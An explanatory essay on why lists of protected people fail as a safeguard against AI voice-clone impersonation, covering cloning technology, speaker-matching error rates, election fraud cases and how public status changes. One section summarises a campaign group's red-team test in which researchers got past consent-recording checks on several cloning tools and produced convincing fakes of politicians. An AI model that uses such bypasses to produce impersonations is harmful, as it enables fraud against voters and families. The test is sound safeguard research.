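# Why lists of protected people fail as a safeguard against AI impersonation

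## Voice cloning, impersonation and two kinds of rule

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. A voice clone is the model or stored profile that makes this speech. Anyone who controls a clone can type a sentence and hear it in that person's voice, even if the person never said it. Companies sell cloning for audiobooks, dubbing and telephone assistants, and for people who have lost the ability to speak. Fraudsters use it to pose as a relative in trouble, a chief executive or a public official.

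Some providers (companies that offer tools for generating speech, images or video) try to prevent impersonation with a protected-person list. The list covers people, mostly politicians and celebrities, whose voice or likeness the tool should refuse to reproduce. ElevenLabs, whose cloning models are among the most widely used, states that it blocks "the cloning of celebrity and other high risk voices". OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) recommended that any broad release of voice cloning come with a "no-go voice list" to prevent copies of prominent figures, and a check that the original speaker had knowingly agreed. The list is based on the idea that a clone is dangerous because of whose voice it is, and the consent check on the idea that it is dangerous because of what the user does with that voice.

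### How a voice clone is made

Before anyone uploads a voice sample to clone, developers train a general text-to-speech model on transcribed recordings of many speakers, until it can predict the sounds that a given kind of speaker would make for a given text. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that was trained on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages. This training gives a model nearly everything required to produce speech, and cloning adds the details of one speaker.

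The user supplies those details as a short recording. In one common design, a speaker encoder turns the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar across recordings of the same speaker. This embedding serves as the speaker's profile. ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning* explains that the system captures a representation of the voice (its timbre, cadence, accent and pronunciation) and stores no recording inside the clone. Qwen's model can also take the recording with a transcript and continue speaking in the same manner, which keeps more of the speaker's rhythm and intonation.

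The user then types a text. The model uses the text and the profile to predict a sequence of sound codes, and a decoder turns the codes into audio. In the faster version of Qwen's system, each code covers 80 milliseconds. Qwen's smallest fast model produces its first sound after about a tenth of a second, quick enough for a live telephone conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a different design, in which the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until what remains resembles how the sampled speaker would say the words.

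Cloning a voice does not require retraining the model for each speaker. ElevenLabs's instant service uses a sample of the speaker's voice to guide generation, without changing the model. The company also sells a slower "professional" service that does adjust the model, and recommends at least half an hour of good audio for it.

Voice cloning now needs very little audio. The Qwen Team advertised cloning from three seconds. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) specifies 5 to 60 seconds. OpenAI tells developers who build a voice for its live speech model to supply a recording of 10 to 60 seconds that contains at least five seconds of actual speech. ElevenLabs' *Instant Voice Cloning* requires at least ten seconds and recommends one to two minutes. xAI's *Custom Voices* sets no minimum but warns that clips under 30 seconds may lack detail and suggests 90 seconds or more. A few seconds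 are enough for a recognisable copy, and a minute or two gives a more expressive one. A social media video or a recording of a council meeting easily supplies either, so a person need not be famous to be easy to clone.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 ordinary Americans with ElevenLabs' instant service and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners. The listeners judged a clone and a genuine recording to be the same person about 80% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median listener made that judgment in 11% of cases. A separate group, asked whether single clips were real or artificial, recognised the clones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

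Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, tested another company's tool on the voices of 100 public figures and got a lower rate, with 59% of responses judging the clone and the real speaker to be the same person. But listeners judged two genuine recordings of the same speaker to be the same person only 69% of the time, so about ten points of the shortfall come from the cloning and the rest from how people hear voices in general. In both experiments, people compared two clips closely, and in Tang and Groh's, most listeners could not name the speaker. A parent who answers the phone and hears what sounds like their daughter sobbing is in a different position, so neither experiment's result measures how often fraud succeeds.

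### What counts as impersonation

Impersonation with synthetic speech means deceiving a listener into believing that a particular real person is talking. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits nearly the same thing, which it describes as impersonating an individual "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which sorts 191 cases of misuse, mostly from press reports, uses the word a little more narrowly. There, an impersonator assumes a real person's identity and takes actions on that person's behalf, while a static fake, such as an altered photograph, counts as "appropriated likeness".

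Under any of these definitions, the sound alone does not determine whether a recording is impersonation. The same audio file can deceive one audience and amuse another that has read the label. For this reason, three common uses of cloning are not impersonation, though a tool that examined only the audio could not tell them from fraud.

Some uses of synthetic voices are licensed. OpenAI hired professional voice actors to record the samples behind its preset voices, and Microsoft offers a library of licensed voices. The actors have agreed to this use, and nobody mistakes the automated assistant for the actor.

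Another is restored speech. Doctors used OpenAI's tool to recreate the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from the soundtrack of a video she had recorded for a school project. Jennifer Wexton, then a member of the US Congress, could no longer speak clearly because of a neurological disease. In July 2024 she chose to address the House of Representatives in her own words through a clone that ElevenLabs had built from her old speeches, as ABC News reported in *A neurological disorder stole her voice*.

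Labelled parody is a difficult case because the target has usually not consented, yet it deceives nobody if the label is clear. Google may make exceptions on artistic and educational grounds. A voice clone can also deceive people when the person cloned has consented, as when a chief executive lets sales staff call customers using a clone of the executive's voice.

### Status and conduct

A protected-person list is the clearest example of a status-based rule, which applies because of who is depicted, such as a candidate or a celebrity. A conduct-based rule covers what the user does, such as cloning a voice without consent or deceiving a listener, no matter who is depicted.

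Suppose a user uploads a minute of a town clerk's voice. If the provider relies on a list, it checks the list and doesn't find the clerk, because whoever compiled it has never heard of them, so the tool makes the clone. Under a conduct-based rule, the provider has to find out whether the clerk agreed and whether a listener will be deceived.

The person asking to clone the clerk's voice might be the clerk, preparing announcements for the office telephone line, a local comedian making a clearly labelled sketch, or a fraudster who plans to call the town treasurer and ask for a payment to a new bank account. The list allows all three to make the clone. A conduct-based rule allows the clerk's request and blocks the fraudster's, while the comedian's depends on whether the provider requires consent or prohibits only deception. If the voice is a senator's instead, the list blocks everyone, even a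 senator who has lost the ability to speak, unless an employee makes an exception.

Conduct-based rules are harder to apply than the comparison so far suggests, because the provider often doesn't know whether the speaker consented or whether the user will deceive anyone. A voice sample doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to be cloned, so the provider needs separate evidence, such as the recording OpenAI requires of the speaker reading a set consent statement. Deception is even harder to check, because it hasn't happened yet when the user uploads the sample. A list check has the advantage of needing only the audio and the list, so it can refuse a president's voice before the tool generates any speech.

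Rules about conduct also go wrong. Joyce Esser, a British woman with motor neuron disease, spoke through a clone of her own former voice. The provider banned her after she had it say "arse", according to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025). The ban concerned her language, and she had impersonated no one, but any provider that judges what users do with a voice will misjudge some of them.

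Companies mix the two kinds of rule, sometimes within one document. Google's *Impersonation policy* for YouTube prohibits using AI to make a "famous person" seem to endorse a product, a rule that depends on the person's status. It also prohibits using an AI version of anyone's voice to pass off a fake speech as real.

### Where a safeguard can act

Between a fraudster's idea and a victim's loss there are five points at which somebody can intervene.

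A provider can find out who its customers are when they sign up. ElevenLabs says it vets customers then, and Microsoft makes developers apply for approval before they may clone a voice. Hany Farid, the digital forensics researcher who co-wrote the 2025 listening study, has called for "know-your-customer" rules like those banks follow.

A list of protected people takes effect when someone uploads the voice sample. That is also the natural point for a consent check, a technical step that tests whether the person whose voice is being cloned has agreed.

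The provider can first see the script when the user generates the audio. A request for bail money in a stranger's voice looks different from a chapter of a novel. OpenAI watermarked its 2024 model's output and monitored how partners used the model. ElevenLabs says it can trace all audio from its models back to the user. Under its *Prohibited Use Policy*, updated in October 2026, the company undertakes to review possible violations in context, including the purpose of the content, and treats failed attempts as violations too.

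Distributing cloned audio also involves other companies. In January 2024, tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the political consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million and that Lingo Telecom, which carried them, was fined $1 million.

The last point is the payment or decision the fraudster wants. A bank can refuse to accept a voice as proof of identity, as OpenAI urged in 2024. A family can agree on a code word, as a researcher on voice and persuasion suggests in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026). These checks work the same way regardless of which tool made the voice or whose voice it is.

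That independence matters because a fraudster can avoid providers. Qwen's speech model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its files and run it without the maker's supervision. When someone runs it at home, nobody vets them, reads the script or checks a list of protected people. The fraud can then be stopped only during distribution or at the final decision.

### The question to be tested

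What share of harmful impersonation can a protected-person list stop, and at what cost to legitimate users? The first half breaks down into three quantities. Let *a* be the share of harmful impersonations that depict someone on the list. Let *b* be the share of those for which the fraudster turns first to a provider that enforces the list, and *c* the share of those attempts that the check defeats, so that the fraudster gives up instead of moving to another tool. Then

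share stopped = *a* × *b* × *c*.

With invented values of 30%, 50% and 80%, the list stops 12% of the harm. A flawless check would raise that only to 15%. Better matching can never raise the result above *a*.

Nobody has measured *a* directly, and the available counts suggest different answers. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) used crime statistics, victim surveys and incident databases for 2022 to 2026 and concluded that the main observed harms were intimate images made without consent, voice-clone scams on families and finance workers, and emotional-manipulation fraud. Deepfake videos of politicians did comparatively little damage, although they were the focus of 71% of the detection papers Raza classified. Raza concedes that all of these sources have reporting bias, so the finding shows which harms are more common and gives a rough sense of the difference, but it doesn't provide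 a percentage. Collections of press reports probably overcount fakes of politicians, because scams on private individuals seldom make international news. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own data.

The FBI counted 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Those scams included fakes of public figures and of loved ones, but the published totals do not separate the two. The totals may also be far too low. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that about 15 million American adults lost money to scams of all kinds that year, and 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake.

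The answer also depends on whether one counts incidents or people reached. The Biden robocall was a single incident, but it reached more people than thousands of family scams. It is also just the kind of case a list exists for, because the man who made the audio used ElevenLabs to imitate a sitting president.

Lists of protected people can block legitimate users, including listed people who want to clone their own voices, parodists, and anyone who happens to sound like a celebrity. Conduct-based rules can also block legitimate users. For example, a consent check that requires the speaker to read a sentence aloud would shut out a patient whose voice survives only on old recordings.

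## How a list of blocked voices works and what limits its length

The best-documented list of protected people belongs to ElevenLabs. In *How ElevenLabs is Preparing for Elections in 2024*, the company announced a "no-go voices" safeguard to stop users from cloning the voices of candidates in presidential and prime-ministerial elections. It started with the United States and the United Kingdom, so the first version needed very few names.

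By autumn the list covered many more people. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024), published shortly before the US vote in November, described the coverage as "hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures, and celebrities". The company also said that it takes action against users who try to generate a blocked voice, so someone can lose their account even if the attempt fails.

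ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a still wider group: public officials, political candidates, celebrities and "other widely recognized figures". The company checks every voice sample users upload for cloning against the list. It adds names in response to its own monitoring, current events, user reports and outside intelligence, and when new election cycles begin. The post gives no count and doesn't define "widely recognized", so a mayor or local broadcaster can't tell whether the list covers them. A published list would also show fraudsters who is missing from it, which is a reason for some secrecy.

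ElevenLabs' help page *What are No-Go Voices?* responds to the question of why the company doesn't add more voices by saying that it is "currently evaluating additional voices" and wants to work with industry partners. It doesn't say what limits the number. One reason is that each name added to the list gives the system another chance to mistake an innocent user for someone famous.

In March 2024, OpenAI proposed its own no-go list to block voices "too similar to prominent figures", which requires somebody to decide how similar is too similar. OpenAI also proposed speaker authentication, which would protect people who aren't on any list. If a user got past the authentication, the list would still block a copy of a president's voice.

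OpenAI did not release its cloning model widely at that point. In June 2024, the company said that GPT-4o, its new model that could speak directly, would use only a few preset voices. This is an allow-list, which permits only the voices on it. It protects the town clerk as well as the president, but it rules out all custom voices, including those for patients who have lost their own.

### From a recording to a refusal

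Providers do not publish exactly how they match an upload against their lists, but the general technique is public because banks use it to recognise known fraudsters on the telephone. Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero (2023) set out the steps in *VoxWatch* and tested them on recordings of celebrities.

The provider first collects at least one recording of each person on the list. A neural network turns each recording into a speaker embedding, which the provider stores. Two of the systems that Peri and colleagues tested use embeddings of 256 and 512 numbers.

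When a user uploads a sample, the same network computes its embedding. Call this *u*, and call the stored embedding of the *i*-th person on the list *vᵢ*. The system measures how closely the two point in the same direction, using their cosine similarity:

*sᵢ* = (*u* · *vᵢ*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*vᵢ*‖)

The score is 1 if the directions are identical and close to 0 if the embeddings are unrelated. With *N* people on the list, there are *N* scores. The system keeps the highest one and blocks the upload if it reaches the match threshold, the minimum score at which the system treats two recordings as the same speaker. Suppose the list has three names, the scores are 0.08, 0.31 and 0.74, and the threshold is 0.6. The third score is above the threshold, so the system blocks the upload. If the voice belongs to someone on the list, matching it to the wrong person on the list doesn't change the outcome.

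Computing power hardly limits the list's length. Comparing one upload with 500,000 embeddings of 256 numbers each takes about 128 million multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in under a second.

Choosing the threshold is the hard part, because two recordings of one person never give identical embeddings. The microphone, the room and the speaker's mood all affect the result. The threshold has to allow for this variation, and some pairs of different people sound similar enough to count as a match too. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different speakers that the system wrongly calls a match, and the miss rate is the share of comparisons of the same speaker that it fails to call a match. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the miss rate, so a provider can't reduce both without a better network or better recordings.

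### How often the matching goes wrong

Researchers usually report the equal error rate, the value of both error rates at the threshold where they match. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, achieved 0.35% on VoxCeleb1, the field's standard test, which uses celebrity interviews. Their system used only four seconds of each recording. On a harder version of the test, in which both speakers always have the same gender and nationality, the rate was 1.06%.

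Celebrity interviews are easy material for these systems. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public systems on 26 sets of recordings that vary in language, microphone distance, background noise and other conditions. The best system had an average equal error rate of 9.96% across 11 kinds of condition, although a system built on the same underlying speech model had reached 0.14% on the easiest standard test. Among the strongest systems, the rate was 26–27% when the genre of the recording changed and 20–22% on the tests of accent and dialect. On one set of very short clips, the average rate across all 18 systems was 31.2% at half a second, compared with 4.7% at three seconds.

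A cloning provider can avoid some of this by requiring at least ten seconds of clean audio. It has less control over mismatched recordings, because its reference for a senator may be a speech in the chamber while the user uploads a clip from a podcast.

Equal error rates are also measured at the wrong threshold for a list. A system that makes hundreds of comparisons for every upload needs a false match rate far below 0.35%, which requires a higher threshold, and raising the threshold makes the system miss more genuine matches. *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2026) reports results for six versions of one network, again with speakers of the same gender and nationality. When the threshold allowed 1 false match in 1,000 comparisons, the network missed 12–15% of genuine matches, depending on the version. At 1 in 10,000, it missed 25–29%. The network was fairly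 small and was trained on only about 6,000 speakers, so a commercial system may well do better.

Faces are much easier to match than voices. The best face recognition system that the same researchers trained missed about 4% of genuine matches on one benchmark and 6% on another, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. A provider of image or video tools can therefore use a longer list than a provider of voice tools while making the same number of mistakes.

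### What each added name costs

Suppose that an innocent user uploads a voice and that each comparison with a listed person has the same small probability *f* of a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all *N* of them come out right is (1 − *f*)^*N*. The system then blocks the innocent upload with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

The table shows the results for an *f* of 1 in 100,000. This value is illustrative and does not come from any provider's system.

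| Names on the list | Innocent uploads blocked if *f* is 1 in 100,000 | *f* needed to block only 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 5,000 | 4.9% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 50,000 | 39% | 1 in 5 million |
| 500,000 | 99% | 1 in 50 million |

The longest list in the table could hold nearly every elected official in the United States. The Census Bureau counted 511,039 of them in 1992, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *America tops half-million elected officials*. Of these, 542 held federal office, 18,828 held state office and 491,669 held local office. The bureau stopped counting them after 1992, according to its page *historical data 1992*, but Ballotpedia's *Previewing our local election coverage this year* (2025) still puts the total above 500,000. Even a list of only federal and state officials would have more than 19,000 names and, on the same assumptions, would block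 about 18% of innocent uploads.

A provider could respond by raising the threshold until *f* fell to 1 in 50 million. But the network in *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* already missed a quarter of genuine matches at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which is 5,000 times higher, and a stricter threshold would miss more. Half a million officials would nominally be protected, but with a single threshold for everyone, it would become easier to clone the voices of people who were on the list from the start, such as the president. The provider could instead set a lenient threshold for the few most exposed people and a strict one for the rest, but this would give officials such as the county clerk weaker protection.

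Even a short list may block mostly innocent users. Suppose a provider receives a million uploads, of which 1,000 are recordings of people on a 500-name list, and it catches 900 of those. With *f* at 1 in 100,000, it also blocks about 5,000 of the other 999,000. Roughly 85% of the blocked uploads then come from people who cloned nobody on the list. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever genuine cases are rare. ElevenLabs' *Safety* acknowledges in general terms that safeguards may "mistakenly block good actors or fail to catch malicious ones".

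These errors do less damage if a blocked user can prove that the voice is their own. ElevenLabs's Voice CAPTCHA could serve this purpose. It compares the uploaded voice with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. A provider that responded to a match with such a test instead of a refusal could tolerate more false matches and so keep a longer list. However, it would then rely on the test for much of its protection against impersonation.

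### Why the comparisons are not independent

The formula treats the comparisons as independent, but all of them involve the same upload. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied software that labels who is speaking in a meeting. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, they explain that when a stranger's clip scores high against one stored voice, the cause is typically a shared channel or setting, which also raises the clip's scores against many other stored voices.

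False matches therefore tend to fall on the same uploads, which leaves more of the other uploads with none, so a list blocks fewer people than the formula predicts for the same average *f*. How much this helps depends on the length of the list. The probability of at least one false match cannot exceed *N* × *f*, however the comparisons depend on one another. For 500 names that limit is 0.5%, practically the same as the formula's answer. For 500,000 names *N* × *f* is 5, which sets no useful limit because a probability cannot exceed 1, and the true figure could be well below the formula's 99%.

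Measurements on lists of moderate length suggest that false matches still increase as a list grows, but more slowly than they would if the comparisons were independent. Peri and colleagues built lists of 5 to 1,210 celebrities and set the threshold so that the system missed 5% of recordings of listed people. With their weakest model, the share of recordings of unlisted people that it wrongly matched rose from 2.4% with 50 names to 16.1% with 500. If the comparisons were independent, the result for 50 names would imply about 22% for 500. This comparison is rough because the researchers reset the threshold for each length.

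A stronger model did far better, with 3.7% wrongly matched on the longest list. Adjusting the scores for recording quality and similar factors lowered this to 2.9%. If the comparisons are independent, 2.9% over 1,210 names corresponds to about 1 false match in 40,000 comparisons. The 1 in 100,000 in the table is therefore somewhat optimistic for a system that also catches 95% of listed voices, but it could be achieved.

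*VoxBlink2* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how many recordings of listed people a system recognised when it was set to wrongly match 0.1% of outsiders. With one reference recording per person, the system recognised 88% of the recordings on a list of 60 people, 69% on a list of 600 and 21% on a list of 6,000. These figures somewhat understate how well the system would work for blocking, because they count a match to the wrong person on the list as a failure, which wouldn't matter to a provider that only wants to block.

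The results are much better with better references and more tolerance for mistakes. With five recordings per person and 1% of outsiders wrongly matched, the system recognised 87% of the recordings even on the list of 6,000. A list of several thousand names is thus feasible for a provider that has good audio of everyone on it and accepts wrongly blocking one outsider in a hundred. Good audio is easy to find for a head of government, but the only recording of a township trustee may be of a meeting, made from the back of the room. The references are therefore likely to get worse as the list expands to lower-ranking officials.

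Dependence between comparisons also affects who gets blocked. Borodin and colleagues describe a few "universal" embeddings that are among the closest matches for many different recordings. If one of these belongs to a listed person, that single name could cause a large share of the wrongful blocks, and the provider might fix much of the problem by replacing one reference recording. That would not help a user who simply sounds like a listed broadcaster. New samples of the same voice are likely to be refused too, so this user would probably be blocked far more often than the 0.5% average across all users.

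### An early list in operation

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ElevenLabs' list in May 2024, when the list was still new. Its report, *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), covered the six publicly available cloning tools with the most web traffic, including ElevenLabs. Researchers tried to make each tool produce five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians, for a total of 40 attempts per tool and 240 overall. In one statement the politician admitted to election fraud, and in another the politician told people not to vote because of bomb threats at polling stations. The voice samples, each about two minutes long, came from one public video per politician. A clip counted as a failure of the safeguards if at least two researchers agreed that it could mislead people.

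| Tool | Convincing fakes | Attempts blocked | Unconvincing results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 25 | 22 |

ElevenLabs blocked all five statements for each of Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Donald Trump, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, but none for Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen or Thierry Breton, even though Macron led France and von der Leyen led the European Commission. This fits the company's announcement that it would begin with American and British candidates.

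The 25 blocks are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because they come from only five voices with one source video each. A system that missed 40% of listed people would still catch all five about 8% of the time. The researchers also did not upload the voices of ordinary users, so the test does not show how often the system wrongly blocks them.

Descript, Invideo AI and Veed used a conduct-based safeguard that required the user to supply a recording of the speaker reading a set statement. The researchers got past this requirement, and the three tools produced convincing fakes in 99 of 120 attempts. For the people it covered, ElevenLabs' list worked much better than the consent checks its competitors used at the time.

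ElevenLabs said it blocks "the voices of public figures at high risk of misuse" and hoped competitors would adopt similar features, as Huo reported in *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024). Callum Hood, the centre's head of research, told Huo that the weakness of some tools makes all of them more vulnerable. A user whom ElevenLabs refused in May 2024 could have gone to any of the other five tools, so even a perfect list at one company would have stopped few fakes of Biden by people willing to try a second website. ElevenLabs reported hundreds of blocked voices a few months later, and its list has probably closed many of the gaps that the test exposed.

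### What a short list does well

Once the provider has an embedding network, adding a person to the list takes some recordings and a little computing time. The check then runs automatically, and it doesn't require anyone to judge the speaker's intent or the speaker to cooperate.

The people on a short list are also those whose faked words can do the most damage in a single incident. A fake of a chief executive's voice could move a share price, and a fake of a president's could keep voters at home, as the fake Biden robocall was meant to do. The Center for Countering Digital Hate collected other cases from 2023. In Nigeria, a fake recording had a party leader and his running mate discussing how to subvert an election. In Britain, two fakes of Starmer appeared in October, and one had him abusing his staff. A list of a few thousand leading politicians worldwide could have included all of these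 politicians, and a provider might accept the number of wrongful blocks it would cause.

Other cases in the same collection show that a list's coverage depends on how the provider defines it. A viral recording in Slovakia imitated a party leader and a journalist. In India, a false endorsement of a candidate imitated the voice of a dead former party leader, and one in Taiwan imitated Terry Gou, a billionaire and former candidate. A list limited to candidates in current elections would have missed the journalist, the dead leader and Gou.

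A short list also interferes with few legitimate projects. Hardly anyone besides the president, satirists and dubbing studios has a good reason to make a realistic clone of the president's voice. The provider can make exceptions for listed people who need a clone of their own voice, as Jennifer Wexton did. Attempts to clone a listed voice also show the provider which accounts it may want to examine.

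These advantages shrink as the list grows. While a list is short, each added name causes about *f* × *U* more wrongful blocks, where *U* is the number of innocent uploads. If *f* is 1 in 100,000, that is ten blocked users per million uploads. Blocking ten users is reasonable if it protects a head of government whose voice people try to clone every week. Adding a town clerk would block just as many users and probably prevent nothing, because perhaps nobody will ever upload the clerk's voice. It makes sense to leave the clerk off, even though a fraudster who cloned that voice could empty the town's bank account.

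To decide sensibly which voices to block, the provider has to know in advance which ones people will want to fake. ElevenLabs relies partly on current events and user reports, but a person usually appears in these only after the public has started paying attention to them.

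## How people gain and lose public status after a list is made

A provider that wants to block the cloning of public figures' voices has to decide who counts as a public figure before anyone tries to clone them. American courts have separated public figures from private people for decades. Their definitions are an obvious starting point for a provider, though courts developed them for defamation cases, where a person's status affects whether they can win.

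### How courts decide who is a public figure

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth killed by a policeman. In 1969 a magazine that published the views of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, falsely called him a "Leninist" and implied that he had a criminal record. Public officials and public figures can win a defamation case only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court held that private people may win with less proof, and that Gertz was a private person.

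The opinion describes three kinds of public figure. An all-purpose public figure has such "pervasive fame or notoriety" that they count as public in every context. A limited-purpose public figure has become involved in a particular public controversy, usually by choice, and counts as public only on the issues it raises. An involuntary public figure has become one without any purposeful action, and the Court thought such people must be "exceedingly rare".

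Gertz was none of these. He had published books, held office in civic groups and served briefly on housing committees appointed by the mayor, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him. The Court therefore looked at his role in the controversy. He had not discussed the policeman with the press and played no part in the criminal case.

A filter can't apply this test, because limited-purpose status depends on the topic in dispute. A scientist might be a public figure in a lawsuit about vaccine policy and a private person in one about her marriage. When a user uploads her voice, the provider doesn't know whether the clone will be used to discuss vaccines or to ask her bank to reset a password, so it has to block her voice for every use or for none.

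A filter has to classify a request while the user waits, but even courts, which rule after the event with evidence from both sides, find it hard to decide who is a public figure. The trial judge ruled that Gertz was not one, the appeals court doubted this, and the Supreme Court settled the question five years after the article appeared.

Being in the news does not make someone a public figure in law. In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a divorce that Florida's highest court had called a "cause celebre". It refused to treat every dispute that interests the public as a "public controversy". A provider that copied the legal test would therefore leave some people off its list while they were in the news.

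Defamation law gives public figures less protection than private individuals, while a protected-person list gives them more. The law protects public figures less partly because they can usually reach an audience to answer a lie and partly because most of them chose a public role. The Court in *Gertz* therefore considered private individuals more vulnerable and "more deserving of recovery". Giving public figures more protection makes sense if the aim is to protect the voters or investors who would hear a fake president. If the aim is to protect the person whose voice is copied, the Court's reasoning supports giving a town clerk more protection than a senator.

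### Ways into and out of prominence

Even leading politicians can gain or lose office quickly. Of the eight politicians in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's May 2024 test, only Macron and von der Leyen still held the same position at the end of January 2025. Biden, Harris, Sunak and Breton had left office, Starmer had become prime minister and Trump had returned to the presidency.

Election dates are known in advance, so a provider can look up who is running in a primary and add the main candidates before the vote. Appointments come with less warning. A president can name a little-known person as a cabinet secretary, and within hours anyone can find a recording of the nominee giving a speech. News events can make someone widely known with no warning. The parent of a missing child may be on every news channel within hours, and a fake appeal for donations in that parent's voice would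 be most convincing in the first few days, before a provider is likely to have added the name.

Suppose people hold the offices on a list for an average of *T* years and the provider takes *d* years to add each new holder. If changes are spread evenly over time, about *d*/*T* of current holders are missing from the list. With a delay of three months and an average term of five years, that is 5%. The missing people are the newest holders, whose voices the public has had the least time to learn. The share can be much higher after an election, when many offices change hands at once. If a third of a parliament's members are new, a list that nobody has updated omits a third of the parliament on its first day.

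ElevenLabs publishes no timetable for updating its list, and in 2024 the list did not keep up with the elections. The May test found von der Leyen unprotected only weeks before the European Parliament elections, while she was seeking a second term. Value the Markets' *Tests find AI tools readily create election lies* reports that Aleksandra Pedraszewska, ElevenLabs' head of AI safety, recognised that there was more work to do.

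People who leave office create the reverse problem. A former president can no longer give orders, but a fake of one can still endorse a candidate or an investment. If the provider removes former leaders, it exposes them to cloning, and if it keeps them, the list grows and so do its false matches. For a list of *M* offices that keeps each name for *R* years after the person leaves, the eventual number of names is

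*N* = *M* × (1 + *R*/*T*).

If a list covers 500 offices with five-year terms and keeps each name for 20 years after the person leaves office, it grows to 2,500 names. Of those people, 2,000 no longer hold the office that put them on the list.

People can be impersonated after they die, as a party leader in India was in a false endorsement. A provider has to decide whether to keep dead people on the list, for how long, and who may speak on their behalf.

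### A rise from state legislator to mayor

Zohran Mamdani was a member of the New York State Assembly, little known outside local politics, when he entered the race for mayor of New York City in October 2024. Eight months later he defeated Andrew Cuomo, a former governor, in the Democratic primary. The table shows which kinds of list would have covered him at each stage.

| Date | Event | Current national and big-city leaders | Candidates for president or prime minister | Prominent public figures |
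|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Enters the race | No | No | Probably not |
| June 24, 2025 | Wins the primary | No | No | Yes, once updated |
| November 4, 2025 | Wins the election | No | No | Yes |
| January 1, 2026 | Takes office | Yes | No | Yes |

A list of current leaders would have omitted Mamdani throughout his campaign and transition, which lasted more than 14 months. For the last 191 days of that period, from the primary to the inauguration, he was among the best-known politicians in the country. In October 2025, before Mamdani took office, Cuomo's campaign posted and then deleted an AI-generated video attacking him.

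ElevenLabs' original list would never have included him. The company had widened its coverage by 2025, but outsiders can't tell whether or when it added him.

A provider could have avoided the gap by listing every state official, because Mamdani had been in the Assembly since 2021. But a list of state and federal officials alone would have more than 19,000 names, and a list that long produces false matches. Listing the main candidates for mayor in large cities would take fewer names. It would also have covered Spencer Pratt, a challenger in the 2026 Los Angeles race. Viral AI videos showed him as Batman and as a Jedi, according to National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026). Those videos can hardly have deceived anyone, so the list would have blocked harmless videos.

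### From "political figures" to "prominent public figures"

ElevenLabs changed its description of who is on the list during 2026. In April, its help page said the safeguard covered "political figures", including those in what it called presidential elections in the US and UK. By August, the company had replaced this with "prominent public figures". It had also dropped a promise to extend the safeguard to other "election cycles", but kept a promise to extend it to other languages.

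The new wording is probably closer to what ElevenLabs was already doing, since its list had included celebrities since 2024. It also lets the company add a journalist, a billionaire or a witness in a famous trial without departing from its stated policy.

However, people are prominent only to particular audiences. The mayor of a town of 80,000 is unknown to the rest of the country but prominent to the residents, whom a fake of the mayor would be meant to fool. ElevenLabs' elections post from the same year uses a different description, which includes "public officials" without specifying a rank. Read literally, that covers the town clerk, whom the help page's wording would probably leave out.

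ElevenLabs doesn't say who decides such cases, what evidence counts or when a person stops being prominent. Its help page also gives no way to ask to be added to the list. Someone who discovers a fake of their voice might get added by reporting it, but by then the fake already exists.

Letting people apply for protection would fix part of this. People often know before any provider does that they are about to take a new job or appear in a major trial. They could prove their identity, supply a recording and ask for a block in advance. This would help a newly appointed police chief who knows about voice cloning, but not one who has never thought about it. If anyone could apply, the list might also grow too long for accurate matching. The provider would then have to reject some applicants and again need a rule about who is prominent enough.

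### Sora and the people who had not opted in

OpenAI tried to avoid that question with Sora, a video app it launched on September 30, 2025. Living people had to opt in by creating a "cameo" of their appearance and voice, and they could choose who used it. In principle, the rule protected an unknown person as well as a film star, and nobody's protection depended on when they became famous.

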